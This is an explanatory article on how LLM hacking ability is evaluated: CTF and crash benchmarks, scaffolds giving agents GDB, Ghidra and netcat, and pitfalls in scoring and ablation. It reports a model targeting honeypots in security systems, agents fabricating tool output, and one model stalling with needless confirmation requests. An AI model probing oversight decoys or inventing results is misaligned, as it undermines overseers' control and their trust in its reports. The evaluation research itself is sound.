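# Testing the hacking ability of language models that use debuggers, decompilers and network tools: methods and pitfalls

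## What these evaluations test and what they are made of

Cyber capability evaluations measure how well a language model can attack software. An evaluator puts the model in an isolated computer system, gives it some of the tools that human security researchers use, and sets it a task whose result a machine can check. University groups, AI developers and government institutes run these tests on new models and report the percentage of tasks solved or the number of steps completed in a longer attack. They use the results to track how fast the ability is growing and to decide what protection a model needs before release.

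### One attempt at a simple task

Many of the tests borrow their format from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, where people solve security puzzles by recovering a secret string, the flag. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) describes one attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4 to find a flag in a disk image, which is a copy of an entire drive stored as a single file. GPT-4 installed disk-analysis programs, listed the sections of the drive and then listed the files in the section that held a Linux system. The text file it was looking for did not appear, so it ran the listing again with subfolders included. This produced far too much output to read, so it filtered the output for the file's name and found the file's location. It then printed the contents, recognised the flag and submitted it.

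The prompt had included a hint that named the disk-analysis package. Without the hint GPT-4 failed the task.

GPT-4 itself only read and wrote text. A scaffold did the rest: this is the software that sends the model its prompt, picks the command out of the reply, runs it, returns the output and asks for the next step. A model running in such a loop is an agent. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the loop as three operations, repeated at each step t:

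- Act: rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)
- Execute: sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)
- Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

Here m is the agent's memory, r the model's whole reply, a the command inside that reply, s the state of the machine and o the output. The scaffold's designer decides how much the memory holds. Zhang and colleagues kept the first prompt and the last three replies and outputs. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, started from a setting that kept the last five commands with their outputs and cut each output to 500 characters.

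The commands run in an isolated environment, usually a Docker container, which behaves like a separate computer that the evaluator can wipe and restart. Yang and colleagues call this isolation crucial for CTF tasks because some of the necessary commands could permanently damage a real system. When a task involves attacking a server, Zhang and colleagues put the server in a second container, which the agent can reach only over the network.

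An agent may have very few tools. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) describes a set-up with one tool that runs a command in the container and another that submits a flag. The command tool can start any program on the machine, and many evaluators use Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security software.

An attempt ends when the agent ends it or reaches a limit. Turtayev and colleagues limited their baseline to ten actions. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a ready-made version of the same tasks, allows three wrong submissions and 50 messages by default.

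The last component is the scorer. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) explains that each InterCode task has a file with the description and the correct flag. The scaffold builds the prompt from the description, and the scorer compares the submitted string with the stored flag. Evaluators still have to decide what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues also award the point when the real flag appears in a command's output, even if the agent doesn't submit it. Turtayev and colleagues found that under the ten-action limit, agents often uncovered the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it, which counted as failure.

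### Flaws, programs and tools

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner meant to forbid. An exploit is the input or small program that uses the flaw. Many of the vulnerabilities in these tests involve memory corruption, in which a program writes data into a part of memory meant for something else. In a buffer overflow, the textbook example, a program reserves room for a short piece of text but accepts a longer one without checking its length, and the surplus overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who can control exactly what the surplus contains may be able to take it over.

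Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Compiling removes the comments and often the function names, so finding a flaw in a binary takes more expertise and guesswork than finding one in source code.

Three programs come up constantly in this field:

- A decompiler translates a binary back into something close to source code. Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency publishes free of charge, is the usual choice. It also disassembles, which means that it lists the machine instructions themselves.
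- A debugger, such as GDB, runs a program under supervision. The user can halt it at a chosen instruction, look at what the memory holds at that moment and let it continue.
- Netcat opens a connection to another machine and passes text back and forth. An agent needs it, or something like it, whenever the puzzle is a server that asks questions and waits for answers.

### Tasks that end in a flag

InterCode-CTF, the source of the disk-image task, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform at high-school level. The agent gets an instruction and some files, which may be images, code or executables. Turtayev and colleagues used models from 2024 to solve 95% of the 85 tasks they kept, and said the set could no longer measure progress. Researchers still use it to test small models that run on local hardware, as *Evaluating Context Segmentation* did in September 2026.

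For *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) collected 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 rounds of CSAW, New York University's yearly competition. They checked by hand that each could still run and still had a solution. The six categories are cryptography, forensics, web, binary exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from the binary) and miscellaneous. Exploitation and reverse engineering, where debuggers and decompilers matter most, make up 90 of the 200 challenges. The model sees only the files that human contestants received, not the rest of the challenge's source.

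Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues graded each task's difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This measure is more objective than the points that CSAW organisers assign by judgement. In one task, the target is a website whose published code reveals a username and password, and whose second login check has a programming error. The agent gets the site's code with a dummy flag, but the real flag is on the live server, so the agent cannot find it just by reading the files.

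The same task shows how Zhang and colleagues give partial credit. They split each task into subtasks, which are questions such as which file contains the credentials, and ask the agent one at a time. In the run they present, GPT-4o answered four of five correctly. It named the wrong file for the login error but still got the flag. The run therefore scores 80% on subtasks but is a full success when only flags are counted.

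*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) uses 15 newly written challenges, four of them unpublished, because competition puzzles are public and a model may have read the solutions during training. Each challenge is based on a technique in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, from scanning a network to smuggling data out. In one, the agent gets a binary without function names and has to extract the flag with GDB.

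### Tasks that end in a crash

Real vulnerabilities have no planted flag, but when they corrupt memory, evaluators can check for a crash instead. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has 1,507 tasks built from vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. All of the vulnerabilities came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs automatically generated input until something breaks. The agent receives a short description of the flaw, the project's complete source code from before the fix, and an executable. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can test inputs and revise them based on how the program reacts.

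The scorer runs the final input on the versions of the program from before and after the repair. If only the earlier version crashes, the input has triggered the flaw that the repair removed. Sanitizers, which are checks compiled into the program, detect crashes by stopping the program and issuing a report when it misuses memory. An input that also crashes the repaired version counts separately, as a newly found vulnerability or a sign that the repair was incomplete.

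CyberGym has four difficulty levels, which differ in how much information the agent gets. At the hardest level, it gets the code but no description of the vulnerability. At the easiest, it also gets the description, a record of where the known crash occurred, and the fix. A CyberGym percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its level.

The vulnerability-exploitation part of Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) also includes crash tasks. The full suite is much wider. According to Turtayev and colleagues, its other subjects include prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), code abuse and cyberattack scenarios. Researchers often use two of its categories, Buffer Overflow and Advanced Memory Corruption, to test whether better tools raise a score.

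Crash tasks use real, full-sized software, with a median of 387,491 lines of code in CyberGym. A crash shows that the agent can reach the flaw, but turning that crash into control over the program takes further work that the tasks do not require.

### Tasks that end in an objective

Both flag tasks and crash tasks mostly test one skill at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) that this is true even of its expert-level CTFs, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. To measure whether a model can carry out such a chain, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network with several computers. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*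 (2026), the objective is to steal protected data from an internal database. This takes 32 steps in nine milestones, including scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next.

AISI also counts the steps a model completes, because an all-or-nothing score would hide most of what happens in such a long task. Models previously couldn't complete the range, but AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did so in six of ten attempts.

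### Who gets the source code

Whether an agent needs a decompiler depends on the material it receives. In CyberGym it always has the source code. In InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench this varies from task to task. The Cybench website task comes with its source code, while a typical reverse-engineering challenge from CSAW consists of a binary and one sentence of description. If adding Ghidra to an agent brings no improvement on tasks with source code, that is very little evidence about Ghidra's usefulness. A debugger can still be useful in such tasks because it shows what the memory holds at the moment of a crash, which source code does not.

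### Capability, propensity and help to an attacker

All these benchmarks aim to measure capability, which is what a model can do when someone instructs and equips it. AISI states that it explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, so the result is not evidence that the model would attack anything without being told to.

That is a matter of propensity, what a model tends to do, and it needs other tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one. OpenAI gave its models very hard exploit-writing tasks and placed honeypots, or decoy targets, in the security systems around them. GPT‑5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra, a newer model and a more capable attacker, never did. The figures come from OpenAI's own simulation, run without production safeguards, but they show that propensity can fall as capability rises.

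Willingness to obey a harmful request is a propensity too. *LLMSecCode* (2024) lists separate tests in Meta's suite for compliance when a user asks for help with a cyberattack and for the ability to exploit programs. In practice, propensity can still affect skill scores. In CyberGym, OpenAI's o4-mini scored low partly because it kept asking the user for confirmation when it should have acted, and the scoring could not distinguish this from a lack of skill.

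A third quantity, uplift, is how much more a human attacker achieves with the model than without it. Measuring it takes human participants, some with the model and some without, and none of the benchmarks above includes them. An agent's solo score is a poor substitute because an expert might supply the one step that the agent always misses, and a beginner might not know what to ask for.

### Why developers and governments want the figure

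Governments were early customers for capability figures. Zhang and colleagues cite the US executive order on AI of 2023, which named cybersecurity among the main risks and urged work on benchmarks. AISI tests models itself and draws advice for ordinary organisations from the results. For developers the figure can trigger obligations that they have set themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

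- It can find zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, and turn them into working exploits of every severity. It must manage this without human help and in many well-protected critical systems.
- It can devise a new attack strategy against well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, when all it has from the user is a general goal.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and it initially restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

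Neither condition is stated as a benchmark score, and OpenAI did not base its decision on one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but the company worried that the model had seen the material in training. It therefore built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It also had experts lead assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, in which Astra found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI ran the published V8 comparison with the access it gives vetted defenders, not the default settings, so the result measures Astra's capability rather than what an ordinary customer would get from it.

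## How an agent is given a debugger, a decompiler or a network connection

The simplest command tool starts a program, waits for it to finish and returns what it printed. This is enough for programs that do one job and stop, such as those that list files in the disk-image task. Some agents have had little more than this. *HackSynth* (2024), for example, prompts the model for one command per turn, and one of its prompts restricts the answer to a single line.

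Debuggers and network connections are interactive. GDB, for example, starts, prints a prompt and waits for input. If the command tool returns output only when a program ends, it waits for GDB to exit while GDB waits for input, until a timeout stops GDB. The model then receives an error or an empty result, neither of which shows whether GDB is missing, broken or waiting.

The same thing happens with a server, such as a practice server that sends an addition problem, waits for the answer and then sends the next one. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments and saw models fail at such exchanges. The command tool passed on netcat's output only after the stream had ended, so the model could not read a reply before choosing its next message.

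A model can work around part of the problem by scripting its steps in advance. GDB can run a list of commands from a file and quit, which is enough if the model already knows where to stop the program and what to inspect. For the addition server, the model can write a short Python program that reads each problem and sends the sum. Scripting gets much harder when the model has to read a reply itself before deciding what to do, because each look then requires a new run from the beginning.

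### Sessions that stay open

The usual remedy is to keep the program running between the model's turns, but not every "persistent" shell allows this. The command tool in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) keeps its state, so a change of folder carries over to the next call, but the model is instructed to run long-lived programs in the background and inspect their output in a file. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a shell that stays open through a pseudo-terminal, which is software that stands in for a keyboard and screen, but the prompt calls for non-interactive options, which rules out programs such as the text editor vim.

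The terminal tool in *SETA* (2026), a project that builds training environments for agents, handles both types of program. It runs every command normally and, if the program is still running at the time limit, turns it into a session instead of killing it, so the agent doesn't have to predict which programs will wait for input. The agent can then use separate calls to read new output, wait, send a line of input or end the program.

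In an open session, the scaffold has to detect when a reply is complete, because programs usually don't signal that they are waiting for input. SETA's tool returns the text once the program goes idle, but a slow program can look idle before it has finished.

Output buffering in the target program can also mislead an agent. Many programs save up their output and send it in blocks when they are not writing to a screen, so an agent that connects to one may see nothing even though the program is already waiting for input. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, use a language model to build the containers for their 658 challenges and instruct it in the prompt to switch this buffering off.

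### CTFAgent and its measured effect

Ji and colleagues built an agent called CTFAgent with three functions for netcat. `start_nc_session` opens a connection and returns the server's opening message, `nc_send_line` sends one line and returns the response immediately, and `close_nc_session` ends the connection. The model can use these to answer the addition server's problems one at a time.

For binaries, they also replaced Ghidra with IDA Pro, a commercial decompiler, because Ghidra often failed to recognise arrays and the code it produced was hard to read. They also added hints for common mistakes with particular tools. For example, when the model requests disassembly, the scaffold shows a hint suggesting the decompiled code, which is easier to read. This hint was added because in some runs the model had started writing a solution from the machine instructions alone.

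To measure the effect of these additions, they removed them all together and gave the model the plain command line again. With GPT-4 Turbo, one attempt per task and at most 30 rounds, solved tasks fell from 73 to 61 out of 100 on InterCode-CTF and from 18 to 8 out of 200 on NYU CTF Bench. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the netcat sessions, because the hints and the new decompiler were removed too. The losses by category suggest that netcat wasn't the main factor. According to Zhuo and colleagues, live servers are typical of web, exploitation and some cryptography challenges, and those three categories account for only two of the ten solves lost on NYU CTF Bench. Reverse engineering and forensics lost three each.

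Ji and colleagues' counts for InterCode-CTF suggest that the module made the model more likely to identify the vulnerability but hardly changed how often it then solved the task. The full agent identified the vulnerability in 82 tasks and solved 73 of those (89%). Without the module, it identified 69 and solved 61 (88%). This is what one would expect if much of the benefit came from more readable decompiled code. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the module helps mainly with exploiting a flaw rather than understanding the task. With a single attempt per task, a difference of a few tasks could also be chance.

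In an interactive session, each line an agent sends to a server uses up a turn. CTFAgent ran out of turns in 23 of its failures on InterCode-CTF and 79 on NYU CTF Bench. Ji and colleagues attribute this partly to the interactive command line, which returns output in small portions over many turns.

### A separate command for each action

EnIGMA, another agent for CTF tasks, has a larger set of commands. Zhuo and colleagues list them in a table because they use a revised version, EnIGMA+, to collect training data.

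| Purpose | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a binary | `decompile` | Prints the decompiled code of a named function, or of `main` if the model names none |
| | `disassemble` | Prints the machine instructions in the same way |
| Debugging | `debug_start` | Opens a session with a program and any arguments |
| | `debug_add_breakpoint` | Marks a place where the program will halt |
| | `debug_continue` | Lets the program run on |
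| | `debug_step` | Executes one instruction, or as many as the model specifies |
| | `debug_exec` | Passes any other command to GDB |
| | `debug_stop` | Ends the session |
| Network | `connect_start` | Opens a connection to an address and port |
| | `connect_sendline` | Sends a line of text or bytes |
| | `connect_exec` | Runs another command in the connection session |
| | `connect_stop` | Closes the connection |
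| Ending the task | `submit` | Hands in a flag |
| | `exit_forfeit` | Gives up |

Suppose a program adds up a shopping bill and gets the total wrong. The model starts a debugging session, sets a breakpoint inside the loop that adds the prices and lets the program continue. When the program stops at the breakpoint, the model uses `debug_exec` to look at the running total, steps forward a few instructions and looks again. Each call returns its output immediately, and GDB keeps its place in the program between calls.

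The list is short, but it does not restrict what the agent can do, because `debug_exec` accepts any GDB command. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) criticises this freedom and warns that someone could write a program that tricks the agent into executing harmful commands.

A model may not use a command it is given. Zhuo and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee that the model will use the special tools regularly. An evaluator who wants to attribute a result to a debugger therefore needs to count how often the agent called it.

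### A tool server that checks each call

CTFAgent and EnIGMA each have tools written for their own scaffold. *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a published standard for connecting models to other software. This let the team combine ready-made servers for GDB and Ghidra with one they wrote for Angr. Angr performs symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and works out which value would make the program reach a chosen point.

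Each tool has a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. To use a tool, the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes a structured call, and the protocol layer checks it against the schema before anything runs. For example, a port number must be a whole number from 1 to 65,535. If the model writes "http" instead, it gets an error and can correct the call. If the call is valid, the server runs the tool and returns the result in labelled fields rather than as raw screen text.

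The check covers only the form of a call, so a well-formed call can still contain the wrong memory address, and the model has to detect that from the result. Hugglestone and colleagues also saw valid calls that never returned and used up the rest of the run, so they recommend a timeout for each call and regular checks that the servers still respond. The agent has a general command tool as well as the specialised functions, and the schema places few limits on it.

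Hugglestone and colleagues tested the system on 15 challenges with four amounts of written guidance, three times each, for a total of 180 runs. The agent succeeded in 77.8% of runs with 55 lines of tool descriptions and in 86.7% with more than 4,000 lines of guidance, but the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant. Every run used the same tools, so the experiment cannot show whether the protocol helps. The researchers acknowledge this and propose comparing two groups of runs with the same programs installed, where only one group reaches them through calls checked against a schema. They also kept no logs of individual calls, so they cannot report how many the schema rejected.

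Two of the challenges show that the choice of tools can influence an agent's approach. One came from Angr's own tutorials, and the agent always solved it within three minutes because the Angr server has a function that does almost exactly what the task requires. The other required the agent to recover a PIN from small differences in a program's response time, a problem for which symbolic execution is useless. Without templates for timing problems, the agent tried symbolic execution anyway and failed all six runs. It solved three of six runs when it had the templates.

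### Reading a decompiled program

A decompiler doesn't need an open session, so even the simplest command tool can run it. The difficulty is that its output is long and lacks much of the original program's meaning.

A stripped binary no longer contains the names of functions and variables. *REBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for recovering names and types, uses numbered placeholders in their place. Ghidra might show a function originally named `ticket_price`, with an argument named `age`, as `FUN_00101189` with an argument named `param_1`. The decompiler also has to guess whether that argument is a number or the address of some text.

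An agent can improve the listing as it works. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) describes an agent that operates Ghidra through an MCP server, renames functions once it understands them, corrects types and saves the changes in Ghidra's database. Its developers steered it towards the disassembly to keep errors in the decompiled code from affecting later decisions. Ji and colleagues' hint instead steers the model towards the decompiled code, but they did not test the hint separately. Which advice is better probably depends on the program and the decompiler.

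The evaluator must also decide whether to show the whole program or one function at a time. EnIGMA's `decompile` command prints a single function, which keeps the output short, but `main` often does little more than call other functions. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) reports that a model given one function at a time lacks information about which functions call each other and about global variables, shared data structures and types that carry over between functions. Radey and colleagues describe a similar problem with splitting a long listing into chunks, since each chunk may refer to something defined in another.

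Reading everything takes many tokens. Radey and colleagues cite a study of 104 binaries in which each model used between 100 million and 500 million tokens, even though the researchers had removed exact matches from the code they were comparing. *HELIOS* (2026) describes a compromise in which a script runs Ghidra over the whole binary and then produces a summary of each function, with its decompiled code, the functions it calls, and its text strings and constants.

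Many scaffolds also cut long outputs. Suppose the ticket program decompiles to 40,000 characters, or about 1,000 lines, and the agent has to find the age at which the price drops. The rule is in a 1,200-character function that begins at character 22,000.

| | Cap of 500 characters | Cap of 3,500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the listing in one output | 1.25% | 8.75% |
| Approximate number of lines | 12 | 87 |
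| Outputs needed for the whole listing | 80 | 12 |
| Outputs needed for the function alone | 3 | 1 |

If the tool keeps the beginning of the output, the agent misses the rule under either cap. It also could not read the whole listing within the ten actions that Turtayev and colleagues allowed their baseline agent. It would do better to save the listing to a file, search it for a word such as "discount" and print the lines around the match. It would then get the whole function at once under the larger cap, or in three pieces under the smaller one. The scaffold should also mark the output as truncated, because otherwise the model may take the fragment for the complete program.

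Some scaffolds avoid a hard cut. The prompt in *Cyber-Zero* (2025) offers a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, so the ticket program would fill ten screens. EnIGMA has a summariser that condenses long outputs, and Zhuo and colleagues use a lighter version because the original took up too much of the model's context. A summary may leave out a number the task depends on, so evaluators should keep the full output in their logs, even if the model never sees it.

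### Interface failures that look like lack of skill

A failed attempt gets the same score whether the model lacked the skill or the set-up prevented it from succeeding. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives missing software, broken connections and badly configured environments as examples of failures unrelated to capability.

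Missing packages are a common problem. In the logs of InterCode-CTF, Ji and colleagues often found agents that tried to install Python libraries they needed, such as cryptography and gmpy2, and could not resolve the resulting errors. These agents may have known how to solve the task. When Ji and colleagues asked open-ended questions about hacking techniques, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo answered about half correctly, while in earlier studies models had solved no more than 30% of actual challenges. Ji and colleagues attribute part of this gap to missing tools and failed installations. Evaluators can prevent some of these failures by installing the usual libraries and listing them in the prompt, as *Cyber-Zero* does.

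Timeouts are harder to interpret. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyses runs of Terminal-Bench, a test of general computer tasks in a terminal. It excludes about 27% of the original trials because of infrastructure errors such as sandbox crashes and failed logins. With several models, including Kimi K2.6 and GPT 5.4 mini, many of the remaining runs hit the time limit before the agent finished. Of the timed-out runs that the scorer graded, 11.8% still passed. Terminal-Bench is not a security benchmark, but agents in hacking tasks use the same sort of terminal and can hit the same limits.

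A timeout can also result from the model's poor choice of method. In one InterCode-CTF task, the agent correctly identified that it had to factor a large number into primes. It then tried slow algorithms until time ran out, although it could have looked the number up in an online database, as a skilled person would have done. A longer limit might also have helped. Some programs have their own time limits to stop anyone from studying them in a debugger while they run, and Radey and colleagues expect agents to run into these because models take so long to reason between steps.

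A malformed command can spoil an attempt at any point, even when the model submits the flag. EnIGMA instructs the model to put the flag in single quotes because `submit` is a shell command. Without the quotes, the shell may read a dollar sign as the start of a variable name and change the flag, so that the scorer rejects a correct answer.

Hugglestone and colleagues use "hallucination" for malformed calls and for calls to tools that don't exist. Other researchers use it for results that the model makes up. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) gives examples from Cybench. One model reported that zsteg, a program that searches images for hidden data, had revealed hidden text, although zsteg was not installed. It also reported that a command had produced the correct checksum, but the value it quoted was wrong. The zsteg case is both an interface failure, because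 the evaluator could have installed the program, and a model failure, because a competent agent would have noticed that it was missing.

Solve rates do not reveal when an agent invents tool output. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) makes this point about EnIGMA, where the agent sometimes wrote tool output itself without having called a tool. Such a run scores zero, as does one in which the agent used its tools properly and got stuck, unless the invented text happens to contain the right flag, in which case it counts as a success. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) therefore traces where each submitted flag came from. It counts an attempt as a genuine solve only if the flag appeared in the target's output after the agent had carried out an exploit, and it puts flags that appear only in the model's reasoning in a separate category.

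To find faults like these, someone has to read the transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 clean transcripts are enough to rule out a fault that affects 5% of runs or more, if a human reader notices 80% of the cases. For a fault in 5% of runs, each transcript has a 4% chance of exposing it (0.05 × 0.8), so the chance of reading 75 without finding it is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%. An automated scanner that notices only half the cases needs about 120 transcripts. The result applies only to the benchmark and model that produced the transcripts, because another model may use tools that the first one didn't use.

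### What evaluators supply now

Recent evaluations often give the agent a plain shell and let the model decide what to run in it. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran 39 Cybench challenges three times each with only three tools, one for shell commands, one for Python and one for submitting the flag. The agent had no special commands for a debugger or a decompiler, and GPT-5.5 still solved 94.1%. *PentestJudge* (2025) describes an agent that works in Kali Linux with the standard tools, which its developers deliberately did not simplify, to approximate what a human tester would have. *unix-ctf* (2026) calls terminal interaction a standard setting for testing agents and names InterCode, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench as common examples.

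Some evaluations still use special commands, as the STRIATUM-CTF servers show, and a few papers can't show what every evaluator does. A plain shell can be enough largely because newer models are good at writing code. A model with a Python tool can write its own program to communicate with a server, or run GDB from a script, which lets it build the interface that earlier researchers had to provide.

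*unix-ctf* argues that terminal benchmarks mix two skills, general programming done through a terminal and knowledge of Unix itself. In a hacking test with a plain shell, both affect the score, along with the ability to find and exploit flaws. "Shell access" can mean a full Kali installation or a nearly empty container in which the agent must first install a debugger. Evaluators should therefore report which programs were installed, whether the agent could download more, and the limits on time and output.

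## Whether specialised tools raise the score

To credit tools such as GDB and Ghidra for an agent's high score, evaluators need to show that the agent had the tools, used them, and would have solved fewer tasks without them. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Availability, use and effect

To show that a tool was available, an evaluator has to start it inside the container, because an installed decompiler can still crash or lack a library. The agent also has to know that the tool is there. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) queried the container at the start of every run and copied the list of tools into the prompt. It gave three models the same toolset, including Ghidra, GDB and Angr, and five minutes per task to find an input or key generator that a small compiled program would accept. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 newly generated tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and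 Kimi K2 solved five. Tool availability can't explain these differences, and the experiment doesn't show what any of the models would have scored without Ghidra.

Evaluators count tool calls in the logs to show that an agent used its tools. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this for three agents on 100 tasks in *CyberBinGym*. Each task gives the agent a stripped program with a real flaw and a stripped copy of the repaired version, but no source code. The agent has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it gets separate credit for taking a flag from a server that runs the flawed version.

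| Agent and model | GDB calls | Ghidra calls | Flaw triggered | Flag taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 4,509 | 803 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 922 | 67 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 8,432 | 1,065 | 64% | 0% |

Kimi K3 used both tools most and succeeded least. This doesn't mean that debugging hurts, since an agent that is stuck will often keep debugging. Similarly, a tool's use in successful runs doesn't show that it helped. Codex ran ROPgadget, which lists reusable fragments of a program's machine code, on 18 tasks, and used it in 15 of its 20 successful exploits. But an agent has little reason to run ROPgadget until it has some control over the program, so most runs that include it were already close to success. Claude Opus 5 managed four of its six exploits without it.

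To show that a tool affects the score, the evaluator has to run the same tasks with and without it (an ablation). The model, the limits and the rest of the prompt must stay the same, and the agent must not be able to reinstall the tool. The evaluator also has to repeat the runs to learn how much the score varies when nothing changes. A stable score doesn't show that the tool helps if every run included it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* nevertheless treats STRIATUM-CTF's similar scores with short and long guidance as a sign that its reliability comes from the protocol, even though every run used the protocol.

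Even a careful ablation that removes one tool from a full set measures only what that tool adds to the others, which may be much less than what it would add to a container with no other tools. Suppose an agent can find the length of a buffer either with a debugger or with a script that tries one length after another. Removing only one of them leaves the score unchanged, but removing both makes the agent fail.

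### Project Naptime

The best-known claim that tools raise a cyber score comes from Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities. Glazunov and Brand (June 2024) described the team's framework, Project Naptime, in response to *CyberSecEval 2*, in which Meta had concluded that language models did poorly at exploiting memory flaws. Glazunov and Brand thought the test made the tasks unrealistically hard. The model received the whole source file of a C++ program and had to reply with a single input string, without writing out any reasoning or trying the input first.

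They proposed five principles for a fairer test:

- **Space for reasoning.** The model should be able to think at length in writing before it answers.
- **Interactive environment.** It should see what its input does, so that it can correct a near miss.
- **Specialised tools.** It should have what a human researcher would use, such as a debugger and a Python interpreter, with an interface simple enough not to overwhelm it.
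- **Perfect verification.** The tasks should have results that a program can check with certainty.
- **Sampling strategy.** The model should make several independent attempts, because Glazunov and Brand found that it explored competing hypotheses very inefficiently within one.

Naptime gave the agent four tools. The code browser displayed the source of a named function or variable and listed the places that referred to it. A Python tool ran scripts in a sandbox, for calculations or building precise inputs. The debugger let the agent run the target on an input, set breakpoints and evaluate expressions when the program reached them. The agent used the reporter to give up or declare success. When it declared success, a separate controller checked for the crash or other required result.

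The team compiled the target programs with AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. In a typical attempt, the agent requested source code, wrote a script to produce an input, ran the target on it and revised the script after seeing the result.

### Three ratios from the same experiment

Glazunov and Brand announced that Naptime improved benchmark performance by "up to 20x". The figure comes from the buffer overflow tasks, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's paper and 1.00 with Naptime. But Meta's score is for a single attempt at each task, while the Naptime score counts a task as a success if any of 20 attempts succeeds. Glazunov and Brand also reran the old prompt with both one and 20 attempts, which allows fairer comparisons.

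| Buffer overflow score | Old prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Old prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the possible ratios are:

- 1.00 / 0.05 = 20, comparing 20 attempts with Naptime to Meta's published score
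- 1.00 / 0.20 = 5, with 20 attempts on both sides
- 0.71 / 0.02 ≈ 35, with one attempt on both sides

The last ratio is also imprecise, because a score printed as 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, which puts the ratio between 28 and 47. With 20 attempts, the ratio is about 50 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the starting score is close to zero, the difference between the two scores is more informative than the ratio. For GPT-4 Turbo, the difference was 0.69 with one attempt and 0.80 with 20.

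The old prompt's score of 0.20 also overstates the model's ability. These tasks award half credit for an input whose length falls within a particular four-byte range, and every solution that Glazunov and Brand obtained with the old prompt earned only this half credit. A score of 0.20 therefore means half credit on about 40% of the tasks. The GPT models scored higher than the Gemini models here because their answers varied more, so they were more likely to hit the right length. If only complete solutions counted, the old score would be zero and no ratio could be calculated.

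So the experiment supports Glazunov and Brand's main point, that the original format greatly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it doesn't justify using any single multiple to measure how much tools contribute.

### What AddressSanitizer contributed

For the second category, advanced memory corruption, Glazunov and Brand added another baseline. They kept the old prompt but compiled the programs with AddressSanitizer, so that memory errors that had gone unnoticed now counted as crashes. They then repeated all the measurements on a corrected version of the tasks, which removed a faulty check that had made some of them too easy.

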